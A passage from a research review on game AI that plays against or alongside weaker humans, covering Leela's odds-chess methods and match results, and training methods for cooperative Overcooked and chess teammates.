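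Morandin and colleagues tried this with three strong networks playing White against a weaker one, which started with two extra stones on the board. White received 6.5 points in return, far too few to make up for the stones. The halfway setting raised the win rates of two strong networks from less than 5% to 12.0% and 22.5%, but the third did not improve. With smaller handicaps the effect was inconsistent, and larger imaginary bonuses never helped further.

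Turning the setting on in every position lowered the strong networks' win rate against copies of themselves from 30% to 22.5% as Black and from 69% to 62% as White.

SAI also won four of five games against Oh Chimin, a 7-dan amateur of professional strength, including one of the two games in which it gave away six points. The researchers had switched off the imaginary bonuses for that match, so the result shows SAI's ordinary strength. The method helps the program keep the score close until its opponent makes a mistake, but it doesn't predict which mistakes the opponent will make.

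### Freezing the opponent's replies

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changes the search so that the opponent keeps making mistakes in it. The method adds one number, N, to Monte Carlo tree search:

1. When it is the engine's turn in the tree, the search picks moves in the usual way.
2. When it is the opponent's turn, the search also works in the usual way until it has visited that position N times.
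3. It then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received.
4. On every later visit, it picks the opponent's reply at random according to those shares, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

Suppose that N is 10 for move B. After ten visits, the search has tried the refutation three times and a more natural reply seven times, because the refutation doesn't look good at first. An ordinary search would eventually find that the refutation is strong and send nearly every later simulation there, but search-contempt keeps sending three in ten. B's value therefore settles near 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63, and the engine ranks B above A.

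The engine still uses the full search for its own moves, so after the opponent's natural reply it can use thousands of simulations to work out how to exploit the mistake. A larger N represents a stronger opponent, and with an unlimited N the method is the same as ordinary search.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds, where the engine starts without its queen, against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, search-contempt |
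|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine gets better and then worse as it searches more nodes. At 100 nodes, it misses many of its own chances. At 20,000, it misses fewer, but it also finds the replies a very good player would make to its traps, so it rejects traps that this opponent would have fallen into. Joshi notes that its style begins to resemble that of engines built for normal chess, which are weaker at odds chess.

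The developers had dealt with this by limiting the search to about 800 nodes a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. It makes sense that the largest handicap had the lowest limit, because an engine without its queen depends most on its opponent's mistakes and is hurt most by assuming perfect replies. With search-contempt, the win rate kept rising as the number of nodes increased. It improved the odds programs' rating against people online by about 150 Elo points, enough to raise an expected score from 50% to 70%.

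The table gives no margins of error and covers only one opponent and one handicap. Still, an increase from 25% to 82% at the same number of nodes is very large, and the method also improved results against people, which makes it less likely that it only suited that one opponent.

### Whose mistakes does the search expect?

The frozen shares come from the engine's own network and a short search. Search-contempt therefore models an opponent who makes the mistakes Leela would make with little time. These may differ from the mistakes people make, as the tests of weakened Stockfish showed. An engine could take the shares from a model of human play instead, but it would have to run a second network during the search.

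The method can also backfire when the opponent is stronger than N implies. In one of Joshi's self-play games, with N set to 5, White could have kept a level position with a rook move but instead pushed a pawn and reached a losing position, worth −0.82 on a scale from −1 to +1. The network initially evaluated that position as about even, and five visits were too few to correct this. Black was a copy running 1,000 simulations a move, which made it much stronger than the opponent modelled in White's search.

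Joshi thinks such games are useful for training because they lead a network into positions it misjudges. In ordinary self-play, both copies avoid many of these positions, so the network's mistaken estimates go uncorrected. Training on such games could also make engines harder to exploit in the way the adversaries exploited KataGo, but Joshi hasn't yet trained a network to test this.

### Networks trained on odds games

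Leela's developers also changed the network. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training an ordinary Lc0 network further on games at knight odds. In these games, Leela used contempt and started without a knight, and its opponent was an engine that imitated strong human play. Joshi says such networks were trained on about 200,000 games, compared with the 44 million that AlphaZero needed to learn chess from nothing.

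In this training, the second slot of S(π, ρ) holds a roughly human-like player instead of a copy of the agent. The network learns how games end when a strong engine with a missing piece faces such a player. This can change its move prior as well as its value estimate, which contempt alone can't do. Search-contempt may also benefit, since a network trained on human-like replies may include some of them in the frozen shares.

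According to the forum post *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the odds project used contempt alone for its first year, and the specially trained networks that followed were much stronger. When the queen-odds program was new, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated its strength at about 1800 on Lichess in rapid games. By December 2025, a player had to be close to international master level, one title below grandmaster, to break even with it in blitz. Rapid and blitz results aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still consistent with a great deal of progress.

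### The match record

The main results against strong players are below. Time controls give the minutes per player and the seconds added after each move. At queen-for-knight odds, the engine starts without its queen and the human starts without one knight.

| Engine and opponent | Date | Odds | Time control | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo Dragon, three matches with grandmasters | Before November 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 7 out of 21 |
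| Leela, David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | 3+2 and others | 3 out of 10 |
| Leela, Aleksandr Lenderman (unofficial) | 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15 out of 18 |
| Leela, Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | 3+2 and others | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Leela, Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Leela, Fabiano Caruana (informal) | January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Leela, Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 14 out of 16 |
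| Leela, Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Leela, 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 22 out of 31 |
| Leela, Jeffery Xiong | Early 2026 | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14 out of 34 |

The comparison between Navara and Liang is the best evidence for the new specialised networks, because the two grandmasters had almost identical ratings. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2 against an ordinary network with its contempt setting on. Nine months later, Liang scored 2 out of 10 at the same speed against a specialised network. Lenderman's result also favours the specialised networks. The samples are small and the players differ, but the change is too large to attribute to luck alone.

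Benjamin, a former US champion, beat Leela 4.5 to 3.5. He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to Kaufman's report, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Leela saved the last game from a losing endgame. Within two days, Caruana, then the world number two, lost to the same program 8.5 to 0.5 in blitz.

Nakamura won the first of his sixteen knight-odds games and drew two others. Kaufman (2025) notes in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that this was a comparatively good result, since players from the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 earlier games against that version of Leela. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that Nakamura then did better at rook odds but still lost.

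The Jerusalem event was a stricter test than most of the online games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the players met at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and could win prize money. Most used real boards, and each had 90 minutes, while Leela played at blitz speed. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5, for a performance rating of 2321. It also won both games at knight odds, and won one, drew three and lost one when it started without both knights.

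In those games, Leela made up for its missing rook by keeping the position complicated, and it usually won through tactics that a master could have spotted with enough time. The players who beat it simplified into winning endgames. Accuracy scores measure how closely a player's moves match a strong engine's judgement. Nobody won with a score below 97%, and some people lost with scores above 90%. Players had to be nearly perfect because Leela could keep the game going through several small errors until they made a serious one.

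### What else changed between the matches

Leela's gambles succeed less often when the opponent has more time to think, because more time raises p, the chance that a person finds the refutation. Liang lost six and drew four of the ten games at 3+2, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. Nakamura scored 12.5% at 3+2 with an extra knight, and Kaufman expects he would be about level with Leela at 10+5.

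Kaufman also compared Leela's rook-odds results in Jerusalem with its blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Its performance rating was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the slower Jerusalem games, a gap of nearly 600 points. The quality of people's play normally differs by closer to 500 points between those speeds. The comparison is rough because the two groups of opponents were very different. Twelve of the 17 rook-odds players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. If these players were, Leela's true performance in Jerusalem was above 2321, and the gap is smaller.

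Better hardware can't explain why Leela did so much better after losing to Navara. It ran on four powerful graphics cards in that match, according to Sadler, while in Jerusalem one card handled up to twelve games at once. Hardware may have mattered more in Nakamura's rook-odds match, because the developers had upgraded the computer after his knight-odds match. That makes it harder to tell how much the larger handicap helped him.

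Three games into Benjamin's match, the developers also raised the search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes. Leela scored 3 out of 5 in the rest of the match, then played about 500 games online without a normal loss. Kaufman acknowledged that this could be a coincidence. Blass noted that before the change, Leela had twice lost to a player well below the level of the strongest opponents. If the improvement was real, the old limit was too low for knight odds even before the developers introduced search-contempt in February 2025.

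"Knight odds" can mean playing without the queenside knight or without the kingside knight. Against Benjamin, Leela scored evenly without its kingside knight but did noticeably worse without its queenside knight. Nakamura's games all used the kingside handicap.

People also improve with experience of the program. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela Chess Zero offered $300 to the first titled player with a high enough rating to finish ahead over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers allowed one extra second per move. Strong players then played more than 400 games with the extra time, and only Xiong, whose blitz rating was above 2700, scored above 50%. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 out of 57.

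Xiong had a losing record on his first day. He said that his earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds program had helped a lot. Many of the other players had also practised at the faster speed first, so the extra second per move can't fully explain their better results at 3+1. It still mattered, because Leela often closed the position so that its opponent couldn't make progress without giving back material, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

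### Draws that Leela should refuse

Leela still makes one mistake because of what it assumes about its opponent. Its odds settings describe a player strong enough to score 50% with the extra piece. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela's estimate of its own score falls below 50%, so it rates a draw by repetition as an improvement, even though it should usually play on against a weaker player.

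Suppose Leela's estimate of its expected score has dropped to 0.40 after the opening. If the opponent is 200 Elo points weaker than the one in Leela's settings, Leela's true expected score is about 0.68, and accepting the draw gives up about 0.18 of a point.

Leela Chess Zero attributes Leela's higher performance rating against titled players in Jerusalem (2417, compared with 2321 overall) to weaker players accepting early draws, while stronger ones keep playing for a win and sometimes lose. The number of draws doesn't support this, since titled players drew 5 of their 17 games at rook odds and the others drew only 3 of 14. But the groups are too small to rule out the explanation, and some of those draws may have come about in other ways.

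The queen-for-knight challenge provides more direct evidence. Participants found it fairly easy to draw because Leela generally allowed a repetition if it was still far behind. The next challenge opened in March 2026, with Leela playing without both knights. To win the prize, participants needed at least ten wins and more wins than losses, so one win and a series of draws by repetition would not be enough.

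Lc0 can already receive a rating difference from the chess interface, so a developer could make Lc0's estimate depend on the actual opponent as well as the missing piece. A rating would still be a poor guide to a player like Xiong, whose rating was the same on his second day even though he had learned how Lc0 plays.

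## Training a teammate for less skilled partners

An odds engine gains from its opponent's mistakes, but a teammate's mistakes hurt both players. An agent that works with less skilled people therefore needs plans that still succeed when its partner is slow or does something unexpected. Ordinary self-play can't teach this, because the partner in training is always as good as the agent.

The usual remedy is to train with somebody other than a copy. Carroll and colleagues trained their Overcooked agent with a model of human players, which requires recordings of people playing the game. The alternative needs no recordings. A developer builds a population of artificial partners and trains the agent to maximise

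the average of S(π, p) over all partners p in the population.

The trained agent is a best response to that population. It will work well with people only if some of the partners behave roughly as people do. Most research since 2021 has focused on getting such partners without human data.

### Half-trained partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play:

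1. Train 32 agents separately by ordinary self-play. They differ only in the random numbers that set up their networks.
2. Save three copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one before any training, one when it earns half its final reward, and one at the end. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze the partners, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96.

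The separate runs supply partners with different conventions. When two cooks meet face to face, for example, one run may settle on passing to the left and another on passing to the right. The checkpoints add partners at different skill levels without extra training, since every self-play run passes through those levels. Freezing the partners forces the new agent to adapt to them, because they can no longer learn to adapt to it.

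Suppose the agent can either wait at the serving counter for its partner to fill a pot, or fetch the onions itself. Waiting may be the better plan if the partner is fully trained, but an untrained partner never brings the onions, so the agent scores only if it fetches them. Nobody tells the agent which partner it has, so it must watch what the partner does and respond.

Half-trained chess networks predicted human moves poorly, and half-trained cooking agents probably don't make human mistakes either. This matters less for a teammate than for an engine that sets traps, because the teammate needs to learn what to do when its partner doesn't help, whatever the reason.

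Strouse and colleagues tested the checkpoints by leaving them out. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with partners the agent had never met:

| Partner | With checkpoints | Without checkpoints | Without checkpoints, but with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

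Leaving out the checkpoints also shrank the population from 96 partners to 32, which may explain part of the loss. The smaller size is unlikely to explain the fall from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners, since the smaller population had none of that kind. Varying the network designs recovered some of the loss but added nothing when the checkpoints were included.

In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens, with agents trained by different methods. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with agents trained through self-play, together in a population, or with a cloned human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of those agents. Removing the checkpoints lowered its score with people too.

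The agent's behaviour fits the explanation. People stood still for much of each game, as did some of the 96 partners, but self-play partners seldom do this. People and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

This was the best result of its time, and later studies mostly use the method as a baseline. The result doesn't show that human data is useless, because the cloned model learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, far fewer than Carroll and colleagues had. A model with more data might have trained a better agent. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by training with several human models at once.

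### Populations built for variety

Fictitious Co-Play relies on chance to produce varied partners, so several runs can settle on the same convention. Two later methods reward partners for being different. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both work.

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) trains all the partners at once and gives them a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of their average policy. However, two partners who each choose left or right at random get the same bonus as a pair in which one always goes left and the other always goes right, because both pairs average out to 50:50. The random pair has no conventions to learn. After building the population, MEP trains the final agent more often with the partners it does worst with. With four partners at the standard setting, it picks the hardest partner 40% of the time and the easiest 10%.

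CoMeDi (short for "Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity") builds its population one partner at a time. Each new partner π maximises

S(π, π) − 0.25 × S(π, ρ) + M(π, ρ),

where ρ is the existing partner that π works best with. The first two terms reward π for succeeding with its copy and failing with ρ. On their own, they would also reward sabotage, since π could learn to recognise a stranger and stop cooperating. The last term, M, prevents this. In these games, π starts alongside ρ, and at a random moment a second copy of π takes ρ's place. Only the reward after the switch counts, so π has to keep the kitchen in a state it can work from even while playing with ρ.

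Zhang and colleagues, whose foraging task varied partners and places separately, measured how much the partners in such populations differ in the actions they choose. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the averages over five kitchens were 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. But in the Forced Coordination kitchen, the two most similar MEP partners were nearly duplicates, differing by only 0.005.

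### The cook who never fills the pot

Two cooks can move differently but play the same role, as when they take different routes around a kitchen but both only carry onions. PopGen therefore starts from roles. A language model writes descriptions of ways to play, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and keeps the most plausible and distinct ones. It then turns each description into a short program that controls a cook. A second model checks recordings of the program in play against the description, and the first model revises the program if they don't match.

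Teiletche and colleagues trained cooks with several kinds of population, then paired them with simple scripted partners. One partner only filled and started the pot. Another only fetched dishes and served soup. These are averages per game:

| Population the cook trained with | Soups served when the partner only fills and starts the pot | Onions added when the partner only fetches dishes and serves | Team reward with the fetch-and-serve partner |
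|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents | 5.55 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 2.96 | 0.00 | 0 |
| MEP | 2.05 | 0.32 | 2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.91 | 12.83 | 141 |
| PopGen | 8.14 | 5.18 | 53 |

The cook trained with self-play agents works well with a partner who fills the pot. With a partner who only fetches dishes and serves, it never adds an onion, so the pair makes no soup. With a third partner, who fills the pot but never starts it, this cook fetches a dish 22 times a game and never starts the pot either.

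Its training partners explain why. When Teiletche and colleagues paired those self-play agents with their own copies, about 80% of the tasks they performed were fetching onions or putting them in the pot. The cook learned to do the remaining jobs and had no reason to learn to handle onions. Training with checkpoints that have half the partners' final skill doesn't solve this, because they still mostly carry onions.

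These populations were poor examples of their methods. The self-play agents never served a soup when paired with copies of themselves, so they hadn't learned the whole task. The Fictitious Co-Play population came from four runs instead of the original 32. The counts show the failure clearly, but not how often a well-trained population would produce it.

PopGen's cook had the highest average reward across the four scripted partners, 121 compared with 86 for CoMeDi's, though results varied widely between runs. CoMeDi's cook did better with the two partners who never touched onions. In a separate test, populations with one or two distinct roles always produced a cook that failed completely with at least one partner, and the failures were less severe with three or more roles. Nobody has yet tested PopGen's cooks with people.

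### Making a partner take another route

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) vary how a single partner policy plays by penalising it for approaching a chosen state of the game. For instance, if the penalty applies to one side of a circular kitchen, the partner has to cook using the other side. It still plays sensibly, but differently from the agent.

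Training alternates between two policies. The partner policy receives a list of penalised states and learns to earn soup rewards while avoiding them. The main agent receives neither the penalties nor the list. It trains half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with the partner policy.

Some states are essential. A partner who can't go near the onions is no use to anybody. The program therefore estimates how much reward a penalty on each state would cost, ΔV, and picks states with probability proportional to

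e^(−β × ΔV).

Training starts with β at 0, which makes every state equally likely, and raises it to 1. At β = 1, a state with a loss of 3 units of reward comes up e^(−3), or about 5%, as often as a state with no loss.

The method also borrows two features from E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training), a simpler approach from 2023. E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that takes some of its actions at random, and adds a small network that predicts the partner's next action.

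State blocking did best when many conventions were possible. In one test, four agents had to reach four different goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 and 236, and state-blocking agents scored 982 and 957. The state-blocking agent needs both the penalised partners and the ordinary copies. In Counter Circuit, its cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the penalised partners and to 69 without the ordinary copies.

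Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven methods in five kitchens, without knowing which method had trained their partner. State blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest rating for teamwork. It averaged 2.9 deliveries a game, a modest lead over E3T at 2.6, and Fictitious Co-Play averaged 1.4. Kang and colleagues chose the size of the penalty and the number of penalised states separately for each kitchen, which gave state blocking some advantage.

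### Many kitchens instead of many partners

All of these agents learn one kitchen at a time. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, went back to plain self-play with a single partner and varied the kitchen instead. If m is a kitchen and S(π, π; m) is the agent's score there with its own copy, cross-environment training maximises

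the average of S(π, π; m) over randomly generated kitchens m.

Their generator takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, moves the pots, onions, dishes and serving counters, and sometimes rotates the result. It can produce about 10^17 kitchens in which a soup can be made. Training excludes the five standard kitchens.

Jha and colleagues argue that this helps with new partners, even though the second slot of S still holds a copy, because it changes which conventions are worth learning. In one fixed kitchen, "I take the top route" works perfectly with a copy. Across millions of kitchens, there may be no top route, and rules such as "get out of the way of someone carrying soup" are more useful. A stranger is more likely to fit in with a general rule like that.

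The researchers recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. The cross-environment agent had never trained in either kitchen, while its main competitors had trained in the one where they were tested. It still scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, though lower than E3T. People rated it the best to work with, and it collided with them least often. A version with some extra training in the test kitchen earned significantly higher ratings than E3T.

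Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent's willingness to adapt explains both its good ratings and its lower score. An agent that goes along with a person's poor plan will deliver fewer soups than one that sticks to its own. Someone designing a teammate for beginners has to decide which kind of agent they want, and judging by score alone would lead them to choose the one that adapts less.

The agents trained on a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T scored zero in 100 newly generated kitchens. They had learned sequences of moves that suited particular squares.

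### Varying both

Zhang and colleagues combined the two ideas in Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They trained six self-play agents across generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained a new agent with these 18 frozen checkpoints as partners, again across generated kitchens.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's group had already tried this combination with standard networks, without good results. CECP adds a task in which the agent's network predicts the kitchen's next state at every step, using its observations so far and the action the agent is about to take. That state also depends on what the partner does, so the network has to learn something about the partner to predict it well. Removing this task clearly lowered the cross-play score.

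In the foraging task, the cross-environment agent scored about half as much as CECP when the partner and goals were both new. In Overcooked, 73 people each played one game with an agent from each of six methods, in one of two kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and the cross-environment agent. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way.

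CECP gives the best direct evidence that such an agent can estimate its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the partner's training stage from the numbers inside the agent's network. The classifier did better than chance and became more accurate as each game went on. In games with people, the players it classed as late-stage partners reported the most Overcooked experience on average, though the relationship was loose.

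The agent also acts on this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and a pot further away contains two. A soup needs three onions. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearest pot and relies on the partner to bring the last one. With a partner from early in training, it more often walks to the other pot and completes that soup itself. An agent that made the symmetry assumption would use the nearest pot every time.

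### Do partners or kitchens matter more?

Jha and colleagues conclude that varying the environment can improve cooperation with strangers more than varying the partners does. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained across many environments still formed private conventions, and they argue for varying both environments and partners. Kang and colleagues got their results without varying the kitchen environment.

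| Method | People | Kitchens | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play, 2021 | 114 | 5 | Above self-play, a jointly trained population and training with a human model |
| Cross-environment training, 2025 | 80 | 2 | Above Fictitious Co-Play, below E3T |
| State blocking, May 2026 | 40 | 5 | Above all methods tested, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and E3T |
| CECP, November 2026 | 73 | 2 | Above Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and cross-environment training |

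Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers set up the rival methods they tested. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests, the cross-environment agent scored 52 in Counter Circuit, and Fictitious Co-Play scored 107. But according to their listed settings, the cross-environment agent trained on only five environments, the standard kitchens, while Jha and colleagues drew on billions. If those settings are accurate, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of environment variety.

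CECP's lead over the cross-environment agent doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners either, since CECP also has the prediction task. CECP's human study included neither E3T nor state blocking, the two strongest methods that vary only the partner. Nobody has tested both CECP and state blocking with the same people.

The evidence is clearest for kitchens the agent has never seen. Agents trained in only one kitchen score nothing there, so training in varied environments is indispensable. When the kitchen is known in advance, training with varied partners seems to be enough, and E3T outscored the cross-environment agent in that case. My best guess is that CECP's combination of varied environments and varied partners is right for agents that will face both new kitchens and new partners, but one study with two kitchens is weak evidence.

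### Chess with a weak partner

Overcooked partners act at the same time. In chess, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied what happens when a weaker player has to continue from wherever a stronger one stopped. They used two team games, each with a strong engine and a weak one on both sides:

- **Tag team.** Before every move, a coin toss decides which of the two teammates makes it. They can't consult each other.
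- **Hand and brain.** The strong engine, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak engine, the hand, then chooses a move with a piece of that type.

People play hand and brain too. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain and a weaker player is the hand, he often picks a slightly worse move that suits his partner better.

The weak engine was Maia-1100, which imitates players rated around 1100. The standard strong engine was a small version of Leela rated at about 3050. Hamade and colleagues built three replacements for it:

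- **The tree agent** runs a Monte Carlo tree search using only Maia's move predictions and evaluations. It therefore plans as if everybody plays like Maia.
- **The expector** looks two moves ahead. In the tag-team game, it considers all four combinations of who might make those moves, simulates them with models of the actual players, and picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. As the brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
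- **The attuned agent** is Leela with further training on games between two teams of Leela and Maia. Its network learns how games end when Maia makes some of the moves.

An example with invented numbers shows how the expector differs from Leela. A sharp move gives a 70% chance of winning if a strong player follows it up, but 40% if Maia does. A quiet move gives 62% either way. Leela plays the sharp move because it assumes a strong follow-up. The expector values the sharp move at 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55%, so it plays the quiet one.

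Each new agent teamed up with Maia-1100 against Leela and another Maia-1100, over 1,000 to 10,000 games. In the tag-team game, the researchers played every sequence of coin tosses twice with the colours swapped, so neither team could profit from lucky tosses. The table gives each agent's share of the points:

| Strong player | Tag team against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela (hand-and-brain version) |
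|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% | 56.5% | cannot play |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 12.5% | 55.0% | 4.5% |
| Maia-1100 | 7.5% | 0% | 27.5% | 0% |

By the Elo formula, the expector is about 315 points weaker than Leela on its own, but its team is about 120 points stronger than Leela's. The tree agent almost never wins a point against Leela in ordinary chess, but it beats Leela in both team games.

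### Ruling out simpler explanations

The ordinary games show that the new agents didn't win by being stronger. Being weaker, and so closer to Maia's level, doesn't explain their wins either. The partner most similar to Maia is another Maia, but the last row of the table shows that two Maias together lost heavily in both games.

In hand and brain, an agent might also succeed by naming the piece that its hand would have moved anyway. The tree agent chose the same move as its hand 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela. Hamade and colleagues tested the extreme case by letting Maia choose its own moves with no brain. It scored 40% against Leela's team, so agreement alone isn't enough.

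### Helping the partner and tricking the opponent

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers measured how many percentage points each move took off the team's chance of winning. In the expector's tag-team games, its own moves lost 1.37 points on average, and Leela's lost 1.16. But the Maia on the expector's team lost 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The expector therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela, but its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's partner.

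A strong player can widen that difference by leaving the opposing Maia in a position where it is likely to make a mistake (tricking), or by leaving its own Maia in a position it can handle (helping). Hamade and colleagues compared each Maia with itself. Comparing the two Maias directly would be misleading because the winning and losing teams face different positions. To measure tricking, they took the opposing Maia's average loss right after the strong player's move and subtracted its average loss right after a move by the strong player's teammate. They measured helping similarly, using the teammate's next move, which comes after one move by the other side.

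| Strong player | Tricking | Helping, when the opposing Maia moved in between | Helping, when Leela moved in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Expector | 1.38 | 0.61 | 1.88 |
| Attuned agent | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Leela, in the same games | −0.27 to −0.01 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.20 |

Unlike Leela, all three agents trick the opposing Maia. The expector helps its partner most, especially when Leela replies. When the opposing Maia replies, the expector probably favors moves that set a trap for it. The attuned agent helps its partner no more than Leela does.

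The tree and attuned agents also seem to steer the whole game towards positions that suit their partner. Even when the Maias had made both of the previous moves, the Maia on their team lost less than the one on Leela's, by 0.56 points for the tree agent and 0.37 for the attuned agent. The expector, which never looks beyond two moves, showed no such benefit.

Hamade and colleagues also built two reduced expectors. One looked only for ways to trick the opponent and scored 62.5%. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponent's next move, so it could gain only by helping its partner. It scored 57.0%. Tricking the opponent is easier than helping the partner because it takes effect one move sooner.

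In a kitchen or an office, unlike in chess, there is no weak opponent to trick, so the 57.0% is a better guide than the 66.5% to what an agent could gain by considering its partner. The 57.0% is still a clear improvement on Leela.

In hand and brain, too, much of the gain came from opponents playing worse. Only the expector's hand played better than it would have alone, and the tree agent's hand played slightly worse. But when the tree agent corrected its hand's choice of move, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 after a correction by Leela.

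One variation links these results to the symmetry assumption. The attuned agent learns from both Leela's and Maia's moves in its training games. A version that learned only from Leela's moves became much stronger at ordinary chess, scoring 36.5% against Leela, but its tag-team score fell to 52%. The researchers suspect that including Maia's moves in the move prior lets the search consider the moves the partner will really make.

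### When the partner isn't the expected one

All of these agents had an accurate model of their partner. Hamade and colleagues also tested the agents with partners they weren't designed for, by replacing the weak player on both teams.

In both games, agents designed for Maia-1900 still beat Leela's team when the weak players were Maia-1100. Agents designed for Maia-1100 were less reliable with Maia-1900. The tree agent fell to 41.5% in the tag-team game, and the attuned agent fell to 37.5% in hand and brain. This is probably because agents designed for very weak players take risks to set traps that stronger players don't fall for. A developer who is unsure of people's skill should therefore overestimate it slightly, at least where there are opponents to trick.

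The expector also played with imitations of 23 individual players rated between 1400 and 1900, using only the general Maia model nearest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was significantly ahead in 18 of the 23 cases. This median is well below 66.5%, but the expector needed no data about the individual players.

Knowing a partner's rating is not enough to design a good teammate for it, because partners of equal strength can play in different styles. The researchers weakened Stockfish until it played at Maia-1100's level. With this partner, the expector and attuned agents designed for Maia-1100 both scored 44%, while an expector designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%. All the partners were programs, so the size of the gain with real people is still unknown.

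### Choosing a method

A developer should first check what human data is available. With millions of recorded games from players of known strength, as in chess, the developer can build a good human model and train or search with it directly. The attuned agent needed only 10,000 games with such a model. On four old graphics cards, the games took about ten hours to generate and three hours to train on. The expector needs no training but plays slowly, because it uses several engines for every move.

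When a developer has a few thousand human games, the choice between training with a model cloned from them and training with varied artificial partners depends on how much the task relies on human conventions. In the two-player Hanabi challenge, the agent trained with a model cloned from the released games did much better with the human proxies than Fictitious Co-Play did. Varied artificial partners are unlikely to arrive at the conventions that Hanabi players share. In Overcooked, where common sense about space matters more, training with artificial partners worked better than training with a model based on a handful of games. A developer with so little data can use it to build a proxy for testing instead.

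The number of environments comes next. Kang and colleagues timed the training on their own computers:

| Method | Average training time |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 1 h 33 min per kitchen |
| E3T | 1 h 40 min per kitchen |
| State blocking | 2 h 27 min per kitchen |
| MEP | 2 h 42 min per kitchen |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 3 h 12 min per kitchen |
| Cross-environment training | 44 h 15 min for all kitchens together |

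For one known kitchen, E3T takes barely longer to train than self-play. State blocking gave better results for less than an hour of extra training, plus the time to tune its settings. Cross-environment training takes as long as state blocking in 18 separate kitchens, so it is worth using when there are more than 18 or when nobody knows the kitchens in advance. CECP needs several times more training than that, because it trains six partners and then the final agent for 3 billion steps each.

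Whatever the training method, the developer should check that the training partners have the weaknesses people are likely to have. Checkpoints cover a partner who is slow or does nothing useful, but not one who is competent at only one job. Testing the finished agent with a few scripted partners, each of which does only part of the task, takes little time and would have exposed the cook who never fills the pot.

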